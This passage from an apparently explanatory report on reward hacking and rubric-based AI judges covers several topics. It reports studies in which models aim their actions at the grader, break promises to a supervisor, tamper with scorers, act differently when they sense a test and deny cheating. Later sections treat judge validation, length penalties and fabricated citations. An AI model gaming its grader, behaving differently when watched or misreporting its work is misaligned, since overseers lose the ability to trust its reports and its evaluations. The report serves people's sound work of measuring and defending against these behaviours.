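The models in CHERRL found the planted preferences by trial and error. A more capable model can work out what its judge probably rewards and aim for that directly. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested for this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents implying that graders reward finishing the task at any cost, and another copy on invented documents implying that graders reward honesty. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Any difference in their behavior must come from their beliefs about the grader.

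They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing graders reward completion | Broke the promise, believing graders reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. These versions mentioned the grader in their written reasoning on about 30% of such tests but aimed their final action at it on about 40%, so reading only the reasoning would understate the problem.

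Ordinary audits have trouble detecting this, because a model that is trying to score well will also behave well when it thinks it is being tested. In one published case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between user and grader as a test and sided with the user. Højmark and colleagues also warn that penalising bad behaviour may only teach such a model what graders now reward. OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how they were being scored (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

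### How often current models cheat

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a reward hacking test of 20 models in which the newest models from those two developers cheated much less than most. The test is part of the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

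The table combines Gray Swan's own figures with others from the same test, reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
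| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made all seven of the models with the lowest rates. Other tests from the same year were less reassuring. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of every attempt by 22 models at 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. An earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in just 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cyber tasks. All five cheated, and most didn't admit it when asked.

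Cheating rates from different tests aren't comparable, because they depend on how tempting the shortcuts are and how closely anyone checks. On the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, 13 older models cheated between 0% and 13.9% of the time, but that doesn't show they are more honest than Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Gray Swan's ranking is more informative than any single figure in it. A low rate may partly reflect a model recognising that it is being tested. These tests look for shortcuts in agents' work, so they provide little evidence about whether the same models pad their answers or flatter when a rubric decides their reward.

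### Testing a judge before use

A team can learn a lot about a judge in a few days, before it spends anything on training. The test below has four parts, beginning with the easiest to interpret.

One way to test the judge is to compare its marks with experts' marks on the same answers, criterion by criterion. If the team has answers from different stages of a training run, the test should use them, because the judge will have to score the trained model's answers as well as the original's. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a check of this kind, with ten answers from each of ten stages. The judge agreed with people on 89.3% of the 664 criteria.

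Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 90% of the criteria are met, a judge that always answers yes will be right 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The judge in that check had a kappa of 0.76, which implies that chance alone would produce about 55% agreement. The always-yes judge would have a kappa of zero.

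Whether a judge's kappa is good depends on how well experts agree with each other. On the professional questions in *PRBench* (2025), two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.589, and the judges o4-mini and GPT-4.1 matched them at about 0.60. *ProfBench* (2025) asked for criteria that anyone with the right expertise could apply independently, and experts reached 0.912 on a similar scale. A judge at 0.60 would be as good as an expert on the first set and much worse on the second. If the experts disagree, the team should rewrite the criteria before blaming the judge.

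**False credits for each criterion.** Two judges can make equally many mistakes and differ greatly in how easy they are to game. A judge that wrongly withholds credit slows learning down, but a judge that wrongly gives it creates something for the model to exploit. *ProfBench* measures a judge's leaning by averaging the difference between its verdicts and the human ones, with 1 for met and 0 for not met. The average alone can mislead, because 12 false credits and 12 false denials cancel out to zero. It's safer to calculate the first kind separately:

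false credit rate = answers the judge credits although experts say they fail / all answers that experts say fail

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three judges confirmed 89% to 98% of the failures that experts had marked, so their false credit rates were between 2% and 11%. They were stricter than the experts overall, which is safer than being too lenient. When the same judges compared pairs of whole answers, they agreed with experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether an answer addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on whether its execution was clear, where guessing would achieve 50%.

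A judge with a good overall rate can still do very badly on one criterion, and finding that criterion takes more data than people tend to expect. If a judge gives no false credits on 20 failing answers, its true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes about 60 failing answers. When each question has its own rubric, few teams can collect that many for every criterion, so most will have to pool similar criteria, such as all the compound ones.

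**Edits that add a trick.** The first two checks use unedited answers, which may contain few of the tricks that training will produce. To test for those tricks, a team can take about 100 answers that experts have marked, both good and bad, add one trick to each, and have the judge score them again.

| Edit | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|
| Add a closing sentence saying that the answer meets every requirement | Leaves the score unchanged |
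| Add good wishes or reassurance at the end | Leaves the score unchanged |
| Rearrange the same content under three headings | Changes only verdicts about structure |
| Replace the answer with a needless refusal and a defence of it | Withdraws nearly all credit |
| Replace working code with stored answers to the visible tests | Fails the program |
| Paraphrase the answer | Leaves the score unchanged |

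As in the ProRubric experiments, the paraphrase shows how much of a score change is noise. If the changes typically vary by 10 points between answers, 100 answers are enough to detect an average shift of about 2 points. Smaller shifts can still matter in training when answers tie, so the team should also look at individual verdicts. If a criterion goes from failed to met after someone adds a boast, the boast caused the judge to give false credit.

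CHERRL suggests how to rank the problems this turns up. The most urgent are features that the judge rewards, that already accompany the model's better answers, and that the model can easily write on request. A team can measure all three properties before training.

**A second judge from another model family** can help, because judges tend to favour answers from their own. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked their own family's medical answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the bias persisted with objective criteria, and that more reasoning didn't reduce it on an instruction-following test. A majority vote among judges from five families did reduce it. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found no such bias. Its GPT-5.6 Luna judges gave an average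 score of 0.874 to their own model's answers and 0.886 to Claude Sonnet 5's. But that comparison had only one model per family, and the bias probably varies with the models and the task.

The second judge is most useful when it disagrees with the first, because disagreements show which answers a person should read. Agreement between judges is less informative. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the parts of a rubric on which five judges from three providers disagreed most. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with human experts did not improve.

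*PRBench* chose o4-mini over GPT-4.1 because the two agreed with experts equally well and o4-mini cost less. That makes sense for scoring finished models. For a judge that will supply the reward in training, Liu and colleagues' results are evidence against deciding on agreement and price. If two judges agree equally well with experts, a team should pick the one that wrongly gives credit less often and changes its scores least when someone plants a feature.

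## Controlling for length

Answers can grow longer under a rubric for two reasons. A judge biased toward long answers may give them credit they haven't earned. Even when the judge makes no mistakes, longer answers can score higher because they happen to meet more of the criteria. Suppose there are 30 points worth making about a question, and the rubric's author listed ten of them as equally weighted criteria. A model without access to the list that covers six points will meet two criteria on average, for a score of 20%. Covering 15 points raises the average score to 50%, and covering all 30 raises it to 100%, even if the person asking wanted a short reply.

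An unbiased judge therefore removes the reward for padding but not the reward for coverage. To check which problem it has, a team can edit some answers to restate the same six points at twice the length. If the score rises, the judge is rewarding padding. Adding six more relevant points will tend to raise the score with any competent judge, because the rubric awards points for them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives this second effect as a reason for adjusting the company's health scores, and adds that needlessly long answers can be less useful to patients and clinicians.

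### Do judges still prefer long answers?

Two audits from 2026 seem to conflict. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a collection of 2,391 comparisons between pairs of model answers. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, which is practically zero.

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested judges on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The correct verdict was always a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. All five judges also appear in the other audit.

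| Judge | Correlation with length, ordinary pairs | Bias score, expanded pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

A score of +0.44 means the longer answer won 22 more pairs than the shorter one. Claude Sonnet 4's −0.12 is a difference of only six pairs, which could be chance. The three judges that clearly favoured expanded answers had lower correlations than the two that didn't, so the correlation evidently didn't reflect this preference.

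The difference in design probably explains why. The MT-Bench pairs are ordinary answers from different models, which differ in quality as well as length. A judge can decide most of them on quality, and a preference for length matters only when the answers are close in quality. A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret. Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge with no length bias might still show a small positive correlation.

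The result from Norman and colleagues is reassuring for ranking models that differ a lot. For training, I'd give more weight to the expanded pairs, because a slight length preference can decide between similar answers. But in both audits, judges gave an overall verdict on a pair of answers, so neither shows what happens when a judge checks one answer against one criterion. A narrow question may reduce the effect of a length preference, or a long answer may give the judge more passages to mistake for a match.

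A team therefore has to test its judge on its own task, adding two edits to the ones it already uses to look for tricks. The first expands answers to two or three times their length without adding content. The second cuts answers short, because a judge that always favors shorter answers would pass the first test. Soumik included 25 pairs of complete and truncated answers, and all five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

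Formatting should stay the same in these tests, because an expanded answer with new headings would mix a preference for length with a preference for formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with markdown formatting (headings, bullets and bold type) to plain prose with the same content. Claude Sonnet 4, which did not prefer longer answers, had a formatting bias of +0.68.

### Length-controlled win rates

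The best-known correction is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 instructions. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length could change the ordinary win rate. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, won 50% of comparisons against itself, but 22.9% when asked to be concise and 64.3% when asked for as much detail as possible.

Their correction predicts the judge's verdicts from three things and then removes one of them:

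P(win) = logistic(model + φ × tanh(length difference / standard deviation) + instruction)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and it turns 0 into 50%. The model term stands for how good the model is, and the instruction term for how hard the instruction is. φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two as 0.96.

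After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, a program sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline, its answers are one standard deviation longer, and φ is 0.8. The length term is then 0.61, which gives a raw win rate of 65%. Without that term, the win rate is 50%.

With the correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same three prompts. The correlation with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. That increase was measured on 38 models and could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The correction worked less well for some other models. An older GPT-4's win rate ranged from 9.4% to 23.2% without the correction and from 21.6% to 33.8% with it, which is only slightly narrower. Some of that variation may reflect real differences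 in quality, since a very concise answer can leave out something useful.

The correction could also be gamed. A developer could shorten a model's answers only on the questions it handles badly, and the regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues guarded against this by discouraging large values of φ, so that the formula attributes poor results to the model first. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, also from 2024, still moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% by changing the requested length.

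A regression like this removes whatever goes along with length, including the judge's bias, the extra chances to earn credit and some of the real benefit of longer answers, without distinguishing between them. That is acceptable for a ranking in which a win should reflect more than thoroughness, but it can undervalue a model whose long answers are worth reading.

### A price per character

OpenAI introduced a simpler adjustment in 2026 with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks drawn from clinicians' conversations:

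adjusted score = s − c × (L − 2,000)

Here, s is the ordinary rubric score from 0 to 1, and L is the answer's length in characters. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, a longer one loses points, and a shorter one gains some. The rate c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard, a selection of difficult conversations. OpenAI estimated the rates by running several of its models at different verbosity settings. The table converts them to a 100-point scale.

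| Test | Charge per 500 extra characters | Charge for a 10,000-character answer | Bonus for a blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional | 1.47 | 23.5 | 5.9 |
| HealthBench | 2.99 | 47.8 | 12.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 3.92 | 62.7 | 15.7 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 0.20 | 3.2 | 0.8 |

HealthBench Professional subtracts 2.9 points for every 1,000 extra characters, so a 500-character paragraph raises the score only if it gains more than about 1.5 points before the adjustment. The penalty roughly matches what models gain on average by writing more, so an extra paragraph has to be better than average to raise the adjusted score.

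The length penalty deters pure padding but not a plausible guess at what the rubric rewards. In the haemophilia example, mentioning fluid resuscitation was worth 7 of 25 points, or 28 on a 100-point scale. At the ordinary HealthBench penalty rate, a 500-character paragraph needs only an 11% chance of earning those points to offset its penalty on average.

HealthBench Consensus uses only criteria that several physicians agreed on, and its scores barely depend on answer length. This may be because such criteria check the main decision rather than a long list of details, which would be a reason to write more of them. But the GPT-5 models already score about 95 there, so longer answers can't raise their scores much.

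For five of OpenAI's own models, the adjustment reverses part of the HealthBench ranking:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Unadjusted score | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,904 | 63.1 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4,222 | 64.2 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2,645 | 60.7 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2,275 | 55.7 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest unadjusted score and the lowest adjusted one. The adjustment moves GPT-5.5, the newest of the five, from fourth place to third. OpenAI chose the formula and also competes under it, which is a reason to publish both scores and the average length, as it does here.

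The adjustment would also have exposed a problem with the medical model trained on a weighted sum in ProRubric. Its unadjusted HealthBench score rose by 5.5 points while its answers grew by about 8,700 characters, and the HealthBench rate would subtract 52 points for that added length. The effect of length on score probably isn't linear over so large an increase, but a team that tracked the adjusted score would still have noticed the problem.

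### The rate has to fit the test

Adjusting for length at the wrong rate can change the conclusion. *MeditronFO* (2026) describes medical fine-tuning that raised Apertus-70B's HealthBench score from 39.4 to 49.3 and lengthened its answers from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. Adjusting for length reduced the gain from 10.0 points to 4.6, but the adjustment used the HealthBench Professional rate of 1.47 points per 500 characters. At OpenAI's rate for ordinary HealthBench, 2.99, the penalty for the extra text would be 10.8 points, which would eliminate the gain.

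It isn't clear which figure is closer to the truth. OpenAI estimated its rates with its own models, while the Apertus scores came from a different judge, and both can affect how much extra text earns. A team with its own rubric should therefore estimate its own rate. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, did this for a Chinese-language test. Their procedure is easy to copy:

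1. Take a random sample of the questions. They used a third of the open-ended ones, 406 in all.
2. Have at least two models answer each question three times, with a request for a concise answer, no request about length, and a request for a detailed answer.
3. Score the answers as usual. For each model and type of question, fit a straight line to the three average scores and lengths.
4. Average the slopes to get the rate.
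5. Use the median length of ordinary answers as the length that carries no charge. They used 1,151 characters for short scenarios and 1,730 for scenarios based on full laboratory reports.
6. Adjust each answer separately, but leave any answer that fails a hard requirement at zero, so that it can't earn points back by being short.

Scores rose by an average of 5.8 points per 1,000 characters. On the short scenarios, the slope for DeepSeek-V4-Pro was nearly twice that for Qwen3.8-Max (7.9 vs. 4.2), so an average over two models is only a rough guide to a third model. The rate also doesn't carry over to English, where the same content takes more characters.

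Adjusting for length did not change the ranking of ten models on the laboratory scenarios. On the short scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro lost second place when its score fell from 45.3 to 40.7. Zhao and colleagues treat the adjusted scores as a check on how much the results depend on length, not as scores free of length effects. This is sensible, because asking for more detail changes an answer's content as well as its length.

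### When the penalty becomes a target

A published length penalty gives teams a new number to optimise. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) used HealthBench Professional to test a clinical assistant built from several language model steps. When they grouped its answers by length, those under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, at 0.47. Answers between 2,000 and 3,000 characters averaged 0.68, and those between 4,000 and 5,000 averaged 0.71. Above 5,000 characters, the penalty outweighed the extra credit.

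They then instructed the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler, preambles and headings over single sentences, but never doses, thresholds, time limits or warning signs. They also added a final step that trims the main text to 3,000 characters. The average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (characters) | 4,383 | 2,789 |
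| Score with GPT-5.4 as judge | 61.66 | 62.72 |
| Score with Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | 67.71 | 65.85 |

(A footnote in the paper has the two Gemini scores the other way round, but its results table gives them in this order.)

Cutting 1,594 characters reduces the penalty by about 4.7 points, but the score under GPT-5.4 rose by only 1.1. If that score includes the penalty, as the paper implies, the answers must have lost about 3.6 points of rubric credit. The system probably cut some content that earned credit, despite the instructions. Both changes in score are smaller than the sampling error of about two points that Cruz and Rey-Blanco give for a single score.

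Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the cuts removed. If they removed repetition and minor details, a clinician gets the same help from an answer about 250 words shorter, and the penalty worked as intended. If they removed a differential diagnosis that the clinician needed, the system raised its score by giving worse answers. I lean towards the first reading, because the instructions protected the most important content and anyone who writes for busy doctors might adopt them even without a benchmark. But the second judge's lower score is a reason for doubt, and clinicians would have to compare the old and new answers to settle the question.

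The penalty can't show whether a response is the right length, because its rate measures how much models' scores rise when they write more, not how much readers lose by having to read more. The 1.47 points are not based on clinicians' time or mistakes. A system can match the rate exactly and still write too much for an emergency or too little for a complicated referral.

The penalty is riskier in a training reward than in a report. A model could learn to save characters by dropping the explanations that connect its recommendations while keeping every phrase that earns points. Shorter answers did little to restore quality in the ProRubric experiments, so a falling average length isn't evidence that the model has improved.

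### How long an answer needs to be

A fixed allowance of 2,000 characters is far too generous for some questions and too small for others. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, measure length against what each question needs. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 prompts for which a very short answer is enough, each with a minimal sufficient answer, the shortest one that is still correct and clear. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. The score is the excess:

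excess length = max(0, answer length − minimal length)

The prompts fall into three groups: 60 empty or ambiguous messages that call for a brief clarifying question, 126 simple factual questions, and 118 requests for one line of code. For each model, the benchmark takes the median excess length in each group and averages the three medians.

Of 76 models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, had the lowest average excess at 23 characters. GPT-5.2 averaged 87. Newer models tended to be slightly wordier, though the correlation with release date was weak (0.21). A single average length would also hide that the same model can be terse on one kind of request and wordy on another. Grok 4 Fast typically exceeded the minimal line of code by 1.5 characters and the minimal factual answer by 153.5.

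YapBench doesn't measure whether answers are correct, so a model that returned nothing would get a perfect score. Its prompts also all call for short answers. Someone who wants to learn a proof, compare treatments or draft a difficult letter may need several pages, and a model trained to minimise excess length on simple questions might shorten those answers too. Borisov and colleagues plan to add tasks where detail helps, as a control.

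Rubric owners can use the same idea without restricting it to short answers. For each question or type of question, an expert writes the shortest answer that would fully serve the user, and the length of that answer replaces the fixed 2,000 characters. The allowance might be 300 characters for the sore neck question and 4,000 for a literature review. This takes expert time, but teams that already collect reference answers to help write rubrics can ask for concise ones.

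The team also has to decide how to score answers that are too short. OpenAI's formula gives them a bonus, and on HealthBench Hard a blank answer would receive 15.7 points before any deductions, more than the unadjusted 12.1 of Apertus-70B. The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a safer reward for a model that transcribes documents. It multiplies the content scores by a factor that falls when the output is much longer or shorter than the reference text, so a blank output gets no credit for being short. The reward includes a separate penalty only for overlong outputs, because penalizing short ones can give a blank output a higher reward than a half-finished transcription.

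## Checking citations instead of counting them

A length penalty depends on how many characters a reference adds, whether or not the cited work exists. At the HealthBench Professional rate, a 100-character reference lowers the score by about 0.3 points out of 100. In the five-criterion rubric from the first example, "Cites sources" accounts for 3 of 15 points, or 20%. An answer that cites an invented paper therefore gains far more than it loses to the penalty, unless someone looks the paper up.

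Looking up the cited work takes the most effort in checking a citation. A judge that reads only the answer can see whether a reference has authors, a title and a year, but an invented reference has all three. To tell whether a reference is sound, the judge has to find the work, open it and compare it with the claim.

In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) had difficulty checking 40,840 citations automatically. An automated search of scholarly and legal databases agreed with hand labels on only 46% of a sample of 50. Adding a language model with web access raised agreement to 96%, but calling every citation real would have scored 88%. On a second sample with more fabrications, accuracy was 72%, compared with 55% for calling every citation real.

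### Do readers reward sheer number?

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, collected about 12,000 votes from the public. Each user asked a question, saw answers from two anonymous models with web search, and chose the better one. The citations were clickable, but nobody had to click them. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the votes:

P(A wins) = logistic(strength of A − strength of B + γ × difference in citations)

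For the number of citations, γ was 0.209. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit lead in citations on the researchers' normalised scale raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 55%.

They also checked whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so users rewarded both almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect.

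Users' apparent preference for more citations may partly reflect other features of the answers. Users also preferred longer answers (0.334), which have room for more citations, and the researchers appear to have estimated the effect of citation count without adjusting for length. More citations can also be a sign of a more thorough search. When one model received a larger search allowance, it cited more sources and its win rate was 63.9% instead of 57.6%.

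Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison for scientific questions in *SciArena*. The 102 researchers who voted in its first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and completed an hour of training. The coefficient for citation count was only 0.039, which raises an even chance of winning a vote to about 51%. Supporting citations helped an answer (0.155), while irrelevant or contradictory ones hurt it by about as much (−0.154).

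Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and found that experts preferred fewer citations. An answer's win rate fell by 3.5 percentage points for each standard deviation by which its citation count exceeded its rival's. It rose by 1.8 points for each standard deviation of greater diversity, which they measured as entropy:

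diversity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of citations that go to source i. Eight citations to eight different papers give a diversity of 3, four papers cited twice each give 2, and one paper cited eight times gives 0.

| Analysis | Voters | Sources available to the models | Adjusted for | Effect of more citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search Arena | The public | Each model's own web search | Model strength | Positive (0.209) |
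| SciArena | Researchers | The same 30 extracts for both models | Model strength | Slightly positive (0.039) |
| SciArena, reanalysed | Researchers | The same 30 extracts for both models | Model, length, content, diversity and others | Negative (−3.5 points) |

The researchers' expertise probably explains part of the gap between the first two rows, since they could recognise an irrelevant paper. On SciArena, both models also worked from the same extracts, so a longer reference list couldn't be the result of a wider search.

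The last two rows draw on the same pool of votes, so the change of sign probably comes mostly from the statistical controls. If diversity stays constant, extra citations are largely repeats of papers the answer already cited. The experts may therefore have disliked the repetition. The analysis is correlational, but 169 expert comparisons from ResearchQA showed the same pattern. Those experts also penalised answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points per standard deviation.

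### What model judges notice

Hou and colleagues gave the same SciArena pairs to four language models, none of which could open the sources.

| Judge | Effect of diversity (points) | Effect of count (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | +1.8 | −3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +7.5 | −2.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +5.2 | Not significant |
| Qwen3 30B | +6.2 | Not significant |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | +7.0 | −12.8 |

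None of the four judges clearly rewarded a higher citation count, so a team shouldn't assume that its own judge does. They did reward citation diversity more strongly than the experts did, and a model can satisfy that preference by citing many different papers it hasn't used.

The researchers also corrupted the reference lists in the ResearchQA answers. When they shuffled the words in the titles or changed the publication years, all four judges became less likely to choose the answer, by 6 to 20 percentage points. Wrong past years lowered preference more than future years, even though a future publication date is obviously impossible. When the researchers swapped the web addresses so that each title pointed to another paper's page, the drop was only 2 to 4 points and was significant for just two judges, so these judges are a poor substitute for opening the links.

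Even with intact references, model judges are weak at this task. The best judge tested in SciArena, o3, agreed with the researchers' votes 65.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A second expert agreed with the first on 82% of pairs.

### An experiment on fabricated citations

If evaluators reward references without checking them, training might teach models to invent references. Naboulsi tested this idea and registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before querying any model.

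The study used 900 questions about US federal case law, scientific literature and medicine. A third asked for well-known works, a third for obscure works that exist, and a third for works that don't exist, so any citation for these would be a fabrication. The study tested three open-weight model families with 8 to 70 billion parameters, each at four stages of training. A base model has learned only to predict text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, first by training it to imitate example answers and later by rewarding preferred ones.

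Each of the twelve models answered every question under four prompts:

- a neutral prompt that only asked the question;
- a request for at least two academic citations;
- an instruction that admitting uncertainty is better than guessing a citation;
- a request for a thorough answer of similar length to the one with citations, with no mention of sources.

This produced 43,200 answers. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. The table shows the estimated rates for the first two prompts and includes a later analysis that added three models.

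| Models | Neutral prompt | Asked for citations | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| 9 post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |
| 4 base models | 11.9% | 10.1% | −1.8 |
| 11 post-trained models | 35.2% | 74.9% | +39.8 |

The main result is the interaction, meaning the change in post-trained models minus the change in base models. It was 47.8 points with twelve models and 41.5 with fifteen, and it appeared in all three subjects.

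The rise among post-trained models is the more reliable part of that difference. Base models often ignored the request and cited nothing, so their low rates don't show that they were careful. Qwen2.5-72B, a base model included in the later analysis, behaved like the post-trained models, and its rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7%.

Asking for citations also tends to make answers longer, which is why the fourth prompt matters. That prompt led to fabrication in about 45% of post-trained models' answers, 28.4 points less than the request for citations. The gap was 12.6 points under the analysis exactly as registered, which accepted any citation that the database search had marked as real. A hand check confirmed only 12 of 20 such citations, so Naboulsi had the language model re-examine 6,852 of them and reported both results. In both analyses, the request for citations had an effect beyond length.

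### The prediction that failed

Naboulsi had also predicted that, across the stages of training, fabrication would rise most steeply for questions about obscure works. These questions have a real citation, but the model is unlikely to recall it and so should be most likely to invent one. Fabrication on these questions did rise, from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the final stage, but it rose about as steeply on questions about well-known works.

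The test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with twelve models. That chance rose to 83% with fifteen, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction.

Reward also does not easily explain when fabrication increased. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after the imitation stage and 17 times as high after preference training, and they did not rise further in the last stage. Much of the increase therefore came from imitation, which uses no reward, although the example answers may have come from models that had already learned to please an evaluator.

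### An evaluator that sees only the surface

To find out what a careless reward would favour, Naboulsi built a simple evaluator that used four features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the authors and venues looked. It did not check whether the cited works existed. The evaluator was trained on answers from one group of models. Given base and post-trained answers from another family, it chose the post-trained one 86% of the time.

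Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations, not from convincing scholarly detail. Among 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the rate fell to 51.6%, and 856 of those pairs were ties. No developer used this evaluator to train a model, so the 86% only shows that a crude reward could favour the models that fabricate more.

### Reward, ability or obedience

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". One rival explanation is that a model lacks the ability to recall the right reference, so it produces the most plausible substitute. This must explain some of the fabrication, since a model that could recall or look up a suitable work would have less need to invent one. But it can't explain all of it, because the same model with the same knowledge fabricates far more often when the prompt asks for sources.

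The fourth prompt rules out length as the full explanation, but not plain instruction-following. Post-trained models tend to do what the user asks, and a model that has to supply two citations but can't check them will invent some, even if no reward favoured invention. Part of the effect also arises because an answer with more citations has more chances to contain a false one. In the fifteen-model analysis, adjusting for the number of citations cut the odds ratio for the interaction from 6.75 to 2.28.

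To separate these explanations, a researcher could train one copy of a model with a reward for including citations and another with a reward for citations that pass a check. If only the first copy fabricated more citations, the reward would be the likely cause.

The rates are uncertain because the automated checker caught only 78% of the fabrications in a hand-labelled sample and one person did all the labelling. The study also included no closed frontier models.

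A rubric's owner can act before settling the cause. One easy measure is to let models admit uncertainty. Across the twelve models, a prompt saying that uncertainty was better than guessing cut the share of answers with any citation from 68% to 32%.

### Scoring support for each claim

The most direct remedy is to score whether the citations support the claims. Two quantities are needed:

citation precision = sound citations / all citations

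citation recall = claims with at least one sound citation / claims that need one

A sound citation refers to a real work that supports the claim it accompanies. F1 combines the two quantities and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a question calls for 8 claims that need support. One answer has 6 citations, all sound, which support 6 of the claims. Another has 24 citations, but 15 are unsound, and the other 9 support 7 of the claims.

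| Answer | Citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few, all sound | 6 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Many, mostly unsound | 24 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

The second answer has four times as many citations as the first. It also has higher recall, though by a smaller margin, because it supports one more claim. The first answer, whose references can all be trusted, scores higher on F1. Removing the second answer's 15 unsound citations would raise its F1 to 0.93, so this score rewards deleting bad references.

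F1 also penalizes wrong guesses, whereas a citation count rewards every guess. Suppose the first answer adds a doubtful citation for one of its two unsupported claims. F1 rises to 0.93 if the citation is sound and falls to 0.80 if it is not, so the guess raises the expected score only if the citation has more than a 43% chance of being sound.

This score also has loopholes. An answer that makes one trivial claim and supports it gets a perfect F1, so the rubric should set the list of claims in advance or pair F1 with criteria for coverage. Repeating a sound citation would raise precision, so each claim-source pair should count only once. F1 also weights all claims equally, so an answer can score well even if its recommendation is the unsupported claim.

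### How to run the checks

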